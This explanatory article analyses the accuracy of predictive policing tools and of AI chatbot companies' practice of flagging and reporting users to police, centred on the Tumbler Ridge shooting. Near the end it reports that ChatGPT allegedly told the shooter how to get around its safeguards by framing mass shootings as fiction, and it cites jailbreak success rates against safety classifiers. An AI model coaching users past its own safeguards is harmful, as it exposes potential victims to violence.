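A fairer test compares how many crimes the software predicted with how many randomly placed boxes would have caught. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 465 boxes measuring 600 feet on each side. Its shifts overlapped, so on average about 9 boxes for robbery and assault and 16 for burglary were active at any moment. Random boxes would therefore have covered about 2% of the city for robbery and assault and 3.4% for burglary.

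| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of predictions that matched | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes anticipated | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Crimes random boxes would catch (estimate) | About 3 | About 4 |

By this estimate, the software correctly predicted about seven times as many robberies and assaults as random boxes would have, but its advantage for burglary could be luck. The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is therefore fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

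But police officers already know a lot about where crime happens. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the blocks. If crime in Plainfield were that concentrated, and officers knew the worst blocks in advance, they could choose 2% of the city where more than a fifth of the crimes would occur. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, wrote that many of her officers believed their own predictions were similar to the software's.

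Crime reports are incomplete, since victims reported only 41% of violent crimes to the police in 2019. If the unreported crimes in Plainfield followed the same pattern as the reported ones, the match rate for robbery and assault would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

A wrong prediction can also do harm. "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there," the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup. In Plainfield, the main cost was the $20,500 subscription for the first year. A police captain there said the department seldom, if ever, used the software and so got rid of it.

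The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to a patrol-planning product from SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had already bought HunchLab, another predictive policing company, in 2018.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people instead of places. The version police piloted in 2013 listed the 426 people with the highest estimated risk of being involved in gun violence. A statistical model estimated that risk from records of who had been arrested together. Police headquarters sent the names to district commanders, who decided what to do about them.

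Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads when investigating shootings.

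If this happened, the list could have seemed accurate because the police acted on it. Someone who checked only whether listed people were later arrested for shootings would count those arrests as correct predictions, even if officers would have found another suspect without the list. The finding doesn't show that the people arrested were innocent, since the list may also have helped officers identify real shooters.

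Later versions scored far more people, reaching 399,412 by July 2018, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model was meant to predict who would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. It scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a nonviolent offense. It did not score people who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification number for them.

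Most people with a score were at low risk. A press analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database counted about 2,250 people on the list who had been involved in a shooting, roughly 0.6% of everyone scored. Being on the list was therefore weak evidence that someone would be involved in a shooting, although a very high score could still be informative. Some officers didn't understand this. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had identified only 16.3% as gang members.

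The inspector general called the scores unreliable, mainly because they were out of date and the data contained errors. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's death, or more weapons offenses in the past four years than in the past ten.

The model also counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so a man arrested by mistake and released without charge could get a higher score. If the police sent him an official warning because of his score, he could face harsher charges the next time they arrested him. Officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, and the department shared the scores with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that these agencies had received no guidelines on how to use them.

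By the time RAND published its study of the first version of the software, the department said it was already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two through five. The department shut down the scoring program on November 1, 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it. It kept its program of warnings and social services, but without the scores.

### Twelve names for every area

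Los Angeles's LASER program, which began in 2011, used a simple point system to build its list and also directed patrols to areas with a lot of gun crime. Each participating police area had to list at least 12 "Chronic Offenders", so the threshold depended on who else lived there. Someone with a fairly minor record could make the list in an area with little crime.

The original rules gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any past arrest with a handgun, and any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. In 2017 the department began giving five points for every violent arrest and every incident involving a gun in the past two years.

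The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found 637 people in the program's database. Of the 255 with a detailed breakdown of points, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime, and about half had none for a gun-related crime. Under the 2017 rules these counts covered only two years, so some of these people may have had longer violent histories. Even so, it is hard to see them as the "violent repeat offenders" the program was meant to find.

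The auditors also found that officers often ignored the points. Of the eight areas they visited, five chose people through informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the point system at all. In the database, 112 people had zero points. A fair evaluation of the formula would need to separate the people selected by their points from those officers chose for other reasons.

The program seems to have had a limited effect on most of the people listed. Almost 30% had no recorded follow-up, and when officers tried to find someone for a compliance check or other contact, they failed about 70% of the time. But the program may have encouraged unjustified stops. Bulletins about listed people were supposed to include a warning that being on the list was not a reason to detain anyone. In one area, they instead included instructions to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable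 suspicion to do so".

The results for places were also unclear. Violent crime fell by 5% in LASER's patrol zones between 2017 and 2018, compared with 4% outside them in the same police areas. About half of the recorded patrol time came from police cars that were not in service, some parked at police facilities inside the zones. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General advised against drawing strong conclusions about either LASER or PredPol from the crime statistics. The department suspended the list in August 2018 and ended LASER in 2019.

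### Feedback loops

Because LASER adds a point for police contact, its predictions can be partly self-fulfilling. Officers see a man's name on a bulletin, look for him and question him. If they record this as a quality contact, his score goes up and he is more likely to stay on the list. Police staff told the auditors that a contact counted only if the underlying incident involved a gun, which would limit the effect, but the department's written instructions did not define "quality contact".

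*To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but arrests were concentrated in a few mostly nonwhite and low-income neighborhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those neighborhoods, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

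Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if the extra patrols led officers to record 20% more crimes in the targeted places. The algorithm rated those places as even riskier, although the simulation had not changed the amount of drug use.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled the process mathematically as draws from an urn. The urn holds one ball for every crime on record in two neighborhoods, A and B, and each ball is labeled with its neighborhood. The police draw a ball at random, patrol the neighborhood on the label, and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball for that neighborhood.

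Suppose the true crime rates are equal, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. The police will tend to send 60% of patrols to A and find 60% of crimes there, so the new data will seem to confirm the old imbalance. If A's true rate is even slightly higher than B's, the share of patrols sent to A eventually approaches 100%. The imbalance grows faster if the police always patrol the neighborhood with the most recorded crime. After 100 more discoveries, the records would show 160 crimes in A and still 40 in B.

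The remedy is to adjust the number of crimes found for the number of patrols. If 60 patrols find six crimes in A and 40 patrols find four in B, the rate in both neighborhoods is one crime per ten patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this kind of correction prevents the runaway loop in their model. A real department would need good records of where its officers spent their time, and LASER's parked cars show how misleading such records can be.

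Defenders of PredPol can fairly object that it usually predicted burglaries and car thefts, not drug crimes. Victims report most of the thefts the police know about, so those records depend less on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that reports from the public weaken the loop but don't necessarily remove it. Patrols may also prevent crimes, which would lower the count in the targeted places. In the Los Angeles trial, the share of crimes inside the model's boxes fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers had the map, though a difference of eight crimes could easily be due to chance.

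An earlier investigation by The Markup found that the software disproportionately sent patrols to low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods in 38 cities and counties. This doesn't prove a feedback loop, because those neighborhoods may have had more reported crime to begin with. Arrest rates in the predicted places were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

### Why extra surveillance lowers precision

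Heavy policing can make a classifier worse even without a feedback loop. Suppose two groups of 100,000 people, one lightly policed and one heavily policed, each include 1,000 who will commit a violent crime. A classifier flags anyone whose record has all three of a set of markers, such as a past arrest, a street stop and a missed court date. In both groups, each marker appears on the records of 60% of the dangerous people. Each also appears on the records of 10% of the innocent people in the lightly policed group and 20% of those in the heavily policed one. If the markers are independent, the results are as follows.

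| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.6³ = 21.6% | 0.6³ = 21.6% |
| False positive rate | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 216 | 27 |
| True flags | 216 | 216 |
| False flags | 99 | 792 |
| Precision | 69% | 21% |

The two groups are equally dangerous, but a flag is right about two-thirds of the time in one and a fifth of the time in the other. Each of the three markers is twice as common among innocent people in the second group, and the three doublings together produce eight times as many false flags. Raising the threshold can't help, since the classifier already requires all three markers.

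Pollanen proves a general version of this result, called the surveillance ceiling. Consider k independent markers and a classifier that flags anyone who has at least a share r of them. Let p be the share of innocent people with any given marker, which is higher in the heavily policed group B than in group A, and let r be higher than both. As k grows, the ratio of the two false positive rates grows roughly like

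exp{k [D(r‖p_A) − D(r‖p_B)]}

where D(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] measures how unusual it is for an innocent person to have that many markers. Adding markers of the same kind therefore widens the gap. If the dangerous people in both groups have the same markers, the best likelihood ratio that any such threshold can achieve is no higher in group B than in group A, and at equal base rates the same goes for precision.

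Real markers tend to occur together, so Pollanen also calculates an example with ten correlated markers and a base rate of 3%. Each marker appears in 15% of innocent people in one group and 35% in the other. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, while precision falls from 64% to 11%.

The crucial assumption is that extra policing puts more markers on innocent people's records but not on dangerous people's. If policing doubled both, the disadvantage could disappear. For example, if 30% of dangerous people in the lightly policed group had each of the three markers, against 60% in the heavily policed group, the likelihood ratio would be 27 in both groups. Pollanen tests a milder change, in which dangerous people in the heavily policed group have about 10% more markers than those in the lightly policed group. This shrinks the difference in precision from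 about sixfold to fivefold.

Public records of Florida defendants scored by COMPAS show a similar pattern. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, but their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). Pollanen presents this as an illustration, not as proof that surveillance caused the difference. The data don't show how many of the risk factors came from heavier policing and how many from differences in behavior.

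### Predicting who will be shot

The best evidence for scoring people comes from Chicago, where researchers tried to predict who would be shot. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), the economist Sara Heller, Zubin Jelveh and colleagues used police records of arrests and victims for almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people their model ranked at highest risk, 13% were shot within the next 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicago resident.

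Being in the top 500 has a likelihood ratio of about 150 relative to the whole city, far above the 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for court tools. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because courts have to distinguish among people who have all been arrested, while most Chicago residents have not been. Still, a tool with a ratio of 6 could not have found a group at such high risk in the general population.

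The model achieved this precision partly because it predicted over 18 months rather than a single shift. It also flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it scored, so it could pick out the small group in which gun violence is concentrated. But flagging so few people meant missing nearly all victims. About 65 of the top 500 people were shot, while at the citywide rate about 2,700 residents would be shot in the same period, so the top 500 included only 2% to 3% of all victims.

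The label, being shot, was also better than those in most police systems. Someone with a gunshot wound usually ends up in hospital and police records wherever officers happen to patrol, whereas many shooters are never arrested, and whether they are depends on what the police do. The researchers found that their predictions did not, on average, exaggerate the risk for Black men, even though the arrest records used as features may be biased. Better labels let researchers measure how much biased features have distorted the predictions, though they don't remove the surveillance ceiling.

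Chicago's official list used similar records and the same 18-month window, so better data alone does not explain the difference. The police scored about 400,000 people and let every officer see the scores. Heller, Jelveh and colleagues focused on a few hundred people and argued for using the predictions to offer social services, because they saw legal, ethical and practical barriers to using them for law enforcement.

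The READI Chicago program tested such an offer. It gave men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job along with cognitive behavioral therapy and other support. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), by Monica Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports on a randomized trial of the program with 2,456 men. An algorithm chose some of them, and outreach workers referred others, as did staff who worked with people leaving prison or jail. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months, so these methods did find people in great danger.

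The evidence that the program worked is mixed. It had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, an index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this drop was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Among the men referred by outreach workers, a subgroup the researchers had planned in advance to examine, such arrests fell by 79% and victimizations by 43%. Both declines remained significant after the correction.

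The declines were concentrated among outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated high-risk. One plausible explanation is that the outreach workers knew things that police records don't contain, such as who was in a current dispute or was ready to accept help. In that case, their judgment and the algorithm's score would be wrong in different cases, so using both could reduce errors.

Of the 500 people the model ranked highest, 87% were not shot within 18 months. An offer of help does these people little harm, as with supportive calls to patients at risk of suicide, and they can refuse it. In READI, 45% of the men offered a place never started. The same list would be a poor basis for police raids, because the model did not predict who would shoot someone else.

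### Britain's homicide prediction project

Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that 32 police forces in Britain had used systems that predict where crime will happen, and 11 had used systems that score people. The report drew on information requests to the police and interviews with people affected, so it shows how common the systems are but not how often their predictions are correct.

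In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The study used police and government data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people to look for ways to identify those most likely to kill. Statewatch said the data included people without convictions and sensitive information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction and that the project was only for research.

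Killing is much rarer than being shot in Chicago's highest-risk group. Suppose that 250 of 500,000 people with criminal records will kill someone in the next year, or one in 2,000. A flag would be right about 0.3% of the time with a likelihood ratio of 6, and only about 7% of the time even with a ratio of 150. The ministry could measure how often its flags would be right by testing its model on later cases, without flagging anyone.

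## Chatbot accounts reported to the police

OpenAI uses software to look for planned violence in what people write to ChatGPT. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the company counted 1.2 billion weekly users, at least 2,400 times the number of people in the British ministry's homicide study. Employees read the flagged conversations, and the company reports a few of the users to the police. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported a user.

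People's writing can reveal intent more directly than a flight booking or a phone record. But people also write thrillers, vent about an ex-husband and ask how a past massacre happened. A reviewer has to tell a plan from a fantasy without meeting the person, and usually knows little about them beyond what is in the account.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's test for a referral to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to the Associated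 Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the chats contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. After an internal debate, OpenAI's leaders decided not to warn the police, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026).

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not catch it. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

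On February 26, O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if the company discovered it under its current criteria. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account to the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

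The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025. But the rule was poorly suited to its purpose, because a person can intend to kill for months before choosing a date, and a reviewer who judges an account only once, on the day it is flagged, won't see that later choice. Because of the ban, OpenAI also lost track of her, although she kept using ChatGPT.

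O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was probably before the killings. If the new criteria were already in force, staff could have applied them to accounts they had already banned for violence, and OpenAI says they would then have referred this one to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any search of banned accounts.

### From classifier to referral

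OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, described the company's early procedure. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and it could report an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn that OpenAI was scanning their chats and might call the police. Six months later, Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain why it had not called the police.

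The present procedure, as set out in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), has four steps:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools flag messages and patterns of behavior.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier activity. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
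3. Investigators examine a limited number of serious cases using structured criteria, much as threat assessment teams do, and can consult mental health and behavioral experts.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The test in the last step has hardly changed since 2025, but OpenAI now accepts weaker evidence that a user meets it. Reviewers can find a risk imminent and credible even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time. This is sensible because a person planning a school shooting doesn't need to tell a chatbot the date, but the looser standard also covers many people who have no plan.

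Suppose that in a year investigators see 100 users who mention a target, a means and a time, and that 10 of them intend to kill. Another 5,000 users express a wish to kill but leave out at least one of the three details, and 20 of them intend to do it. If investigators refer only the users who mention all three, 10% of the 100 referrals are right, but they miss 20 people who intend to kill. Referring all 5,100 users would catch all 30, but only 0.6% of the referrals would be right.

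The experts therefore have to be good at choosing among the 5,000. If they picked 250 of them and caught 10 of the 20, the company would make 350 referrals in total, and 20 of them, or 6%, would be correct. OpenAI has published nothing on how well its experts choose.

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. A person may learn that they were referred only when officers come to their door.

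### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. That is about one for every 6 million weekly users. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" but gave almost no further detail, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know:

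- how many accounts the software flagged and how many of those a person reviewed
- how many referrals concerned a threat to a particular person and how many a mass attack
- which countries' police received them, and how many arrests, charges and convictions followed
- how many referrals turned out to be wrong
- how many referrals OpenAI made in earlier quarters, under the same or stricter criteria
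- how many people carried out attacks after using ChatGPT without a referral

The announcement also left out the number of accounts banned or paused, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes.

OpenAI gives more exact figures for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. These reports are easier to count and check because American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse images, and an image can be illegal whatever the user meant to do with it. In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, along with 28 emergency requests. OpenAI therefore volunteered more referrals in one quarter than it had received requests for content in the previous two quarters.

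OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company says the report will contain "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals.

### An imaginary screen of 1.2 billion people

Nobody outside the company knows its error rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 50 of the 1.2 billion weekly users are planning a mass attack, and that the software flags 80% of them and one innocent user in 100,000. It would then flag 40 attackers and about 12,000 innocent people. The table adds two possible results of human review. In both, reviewers wrongly dismiss four of the flagged attackers.

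| | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 50 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 24 million |
| Flagged by the software | 40 | 12,000 | 1 in 301 |
| Left if reviewers dismiss 90% of innocent users | 36 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Left if reviewers dismiss 99% of innocent users | 36 | 120 | 23% |

The imaginary software has a likelihood ratio of 80,000, about 13 times that of the better SKYNET model. Even so, only one flag in 301 is right, because the base rate is so low. For half its flags to be right, it could flag no more than one innocent user in 30 million.

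The usefulness of the review therefore depends largely on whether the reviewers see information the software did not use, such as an earlier chat in which the user asked for help writing a thriller.

The precision of OpenAI's actual referrals could be well above or below these figures. People who threaten a former partner are far more common than people who plan a massacre, so a company that refers both will be right more often than one that refers only suspected mass attackers. If all 50 hypothetical attackers were among 200 people referred in a quarter, the other 150 might include dangerous stalkers, or they might all have been angry or making something up.

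### The reviewers' queue

In the imaginary example, reviewing 12,040 accounts at 15 minutes each would take about 3,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for a quarter. If the software instead flagged one innocent user in 1,000, the review would take about 600 people. A company could avoid hiring them by raising the threshold for flagging, which would miss more attackers, or by spending less time on each account, which would make the review worse.

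The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of OpenAI reviewers who had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One former reviewer felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

Delay matters more here than at an airport, because the test is whether a threat is imminent. Suppose the software sends reviewers 1,000 conversations a day and they can read 900. After three months, about 9,000 conversations are waiting, and each new one waits ten days. Reviewers would then not see a threat to kill someone this weekend until the following week. Reading the most alarming conversations first helps, but it relies on the same software to identify them.

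### Judging a warning after the attack

The reviewers who judged the chats from June 2025 had many other accounts to judge and didn't know that killings would follow. After the killings, many people thought the chats were an obvious warning. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, was looking back at this one account when he said, "It looks like OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent this tragedy" (Cheng and Jones, Reuters, February 2026).

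In the imaginary example, suppose that every flagged account contains a graphic description of a mass shooting. An investigator who opens the 40 attackers' accounts afterwards will find such a description in every one, and it will look like a near-certain sign. But the 12,040 flagged accounts include, for every attacker, 300 harmless users who wrote the same thing. Nobody investigates those users after an attack, so the investigator measures the sign's sensitivity and not its precision, which is what the reviewer needed.

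A long record also contains many details, and those that fit the outcome stand out in hindsight. The magazine Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar 3D-printed "super cute". The remark is chilling to anyone who knows what happened at the school, but it might seem merely foolish in the chats of a gun hobbyist who never hurt anyone.

She opened the second account after the ban, so its messages can't be used to judge whether the reviewers decided correctly in June 2025. They are relevant to OpenAI's failure to notice that she had returned, and to what the chatbot told her.

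O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account has the same weakness as other judgments made after the attack. It would be more informative if OpenAI also said how many of the other accounts it banned that summer would meet the new criteria. If ten would, the new rule is a clear improvement, but if 10,000 would, catching this case would have meant reporting thousands of people, nearly all of whom have since harmed nobody.

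OpenAI's leaders debated a referral at the time, so the account evidently stood out before anyone knew what would happen, and hindsight only partly excuses the company. To test whether such accounts are recognizable, OpenAI could take the chats of several little-known attackers, cut them off at the date of the first flag, mix them with chats from other banned accounts and ask experienced assessors which ones they would refer. The assessors must not know the outcomes, so the Tumbler Ridge case would no longer work because any assessor would recognize it.

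### Referrals that ended in arrest

OpenAI supported its claim about violent plots with links to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer from Espírito Santo, Brazil. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

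The farmer denies guilt. Rijo reports that his lawyer argues OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, this is a serious gap, because the replies could show whether he was developing a story with the chatbot, or whether it suggested some of the ideas. The dates imply that his detention began around June 20, so the referral was probably not one of the 200 from the third quarter.

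The other link leads to a report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. In what may be the same case, a Florida man repeatedly typed detailed threats to kill and sexually assault his former girlfriend and her family. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the police arrested him. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*, an AI-generated summary of the case, says OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm. A case like this is easier to assess than a vague fantasy about a massacre, because the police can ask the former girlfriend whether he has been following her.

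Wilkins reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) that Anthropic's software flagged a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. She had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read the chats and judged the threat credible, and the company told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

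The charge concerns what she wrote, so a conviction wouldn't necessarily establish that she meant to attack anyone. People usually make threats to frighten someone, which doesn't work if they believe nobody will read them. But somebody who writes a real plan in a diary has no reason to exaggerate it. The chats alone may not show whether she had a real plan. Evidence that she had bought a gun or visited the building would help much more.

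Arrests are therefore a poor measure of whether referrals are right. The police act on the messages the company sent them, so an arrest often shows only that the police also found the messages alarming. OpenAI could report how many referrals led the police to independent evidence, such as a weapon or a victim who had already received threats, and how many cases the police closed after talking to the user.

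### The lawsuits

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026. In September, people who were teachers or students at the school during the shooting filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). His government has since sued OpenAI too.

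The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the chats, and of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". A court can assess the second accusation without deciding whether anyone could have predicted the attack, because it concerns what ChatGPT wrote. In September, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by changing ChatGPT's answers, without reporting anyone.

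OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said the witnesses and records are there, and the cases involve the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health services (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chats secret. She ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Once the chats are public, outsiders should be able to compare what the shooter wrote before and after the ban.

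The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, chatbot conversations may have less legal protection than emails.

The suits could also lead companies to report more users. If a company risks large damages for each attack by a user it didn't report, and pays almost nothing for a false referral, it will save money by reporting even users who are very unlikely to be dangerous, and those it wrongly reports will suffer the consequences.

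In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A legal duty to report would also need a threshold. If a law required companies to report every "credible" threat without defining the word, they would still have to make the decision OpenAI faced in June 2025, and they would be penalized if they wrongly decided not to report.

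### The argument for reporting more

The families and the province argue that OpenAI knew enough to act. It considered the account dangerous enough to close, but closing it protected the company's service and not the people of Tumbler Ridge. Tracy Vaillancourt, a professor at the University of Ottawa who studies youth violence, called the decision "a missed opportunity" but acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult.

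A better argument than hindsight is that the police have information the company lacks. Officers knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned. Neither fact was in her ChatGPT account, as far as anyone has reported, and the police did not know about the chats.

In the imaginary example, suppose that 30% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent users have a police record of this kind. Then 12 of the 40 flagged attackers and 12 of the 12,000 flagged innocent users would have one. A flag would be right half the time among these 24 people, compared with one time in 301 among everyone flagged.

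But to find those 24 people, somebody has to compare all 12,040 names with police files. Either the company sends thousands of innocent users' names to the police, or the police give the company access to their records. The check would also miss the 28 attackers without a record. And a person with a history of mental health calls is more likely to come under suspicion than someone without one who wrote the same words.

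It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police already had reasons for concern and had dealt with the household's guns. A report about violent chats might have persuaded them to keep the guns, or they might have filed it without acting on it. Crime experts told Reuters that the authorities may have missed other chances to intervene.

### Privacy and people in distress

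Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned that AI companies could become "deputized as a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". She expects the invasions of privacy to disproportionately affect people who are already marginalized. Police normally need a reason to look into someone's private writing. A company that scans every conversation starts without suspecting anyone, and when it refers a user to the police, they get the results of a search they didn't have to justify.

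OpenAI gave another reason for caution in February 2026, saying that intervening can distress young people and their families. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts about hurting others that horrify them and that they don't act on. They may describe these thoughts to a chatbot because they are too ashamed to tell anyone else. Reviewers who read such a message out of context could mistake the symptom for a plan to hurt someone, and a police visit could then seem to confirm the person's fear that they are dangerous.

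People may also stop confiding in chatbots. A teenager who learns that the company reads violent messages may hide violent thoughts from a chatbot that could have suggested a crisis line, and may not tell anyone else. Nobody knows how often this happens, and this worry alone shouldn't decide whether to report an account. A user who has named a victim and bought a weapon has also given up much of any claim to be left alone.

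Attackers can adapt to this signature, as they can to others, by switching to a chatbot whose maker doesn't monitor it or by running a model on their own computer. Writers of violent fiction would keep triggering the software because they have nothing to hide.

### Blocking the answer

A chatbot company can also use a classifier to refuse a request. Many requests for help with weapons are dangerous whoever makes them, so the company can refuse them without knowing what the user intends. If ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a curious chemistry student and a terrorist get the same refusal. OpenAI's new limits on details of past mass attacks likewise apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking".

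Anthropic has published error rates for classifiers that block questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that adding the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the same evaluation, the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

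Nearly all of those refusals are presumably false alarms, since so few users want to build such a weapon. A rate of 0.05% would still be far too high for referrals to the police, because a company that wrongly reported that share of 1.2 billion users would hand over the names of 600,000 innocent people. The rate is tolerable for refusals because a user who is wrongly refused can usually rephrase the question or look up the answer elsewhere. If errors were independent, somebody who made 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one mistaken refusal.

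Requests for help with hacking are harder to sort by content. A hospital's security team may need to test its network with the same attack code a criminal would use, so refusing the request could leave the hospital vulnerable. A company can answer such requests from verified security staff, but then it is again judging the user as well as the request.

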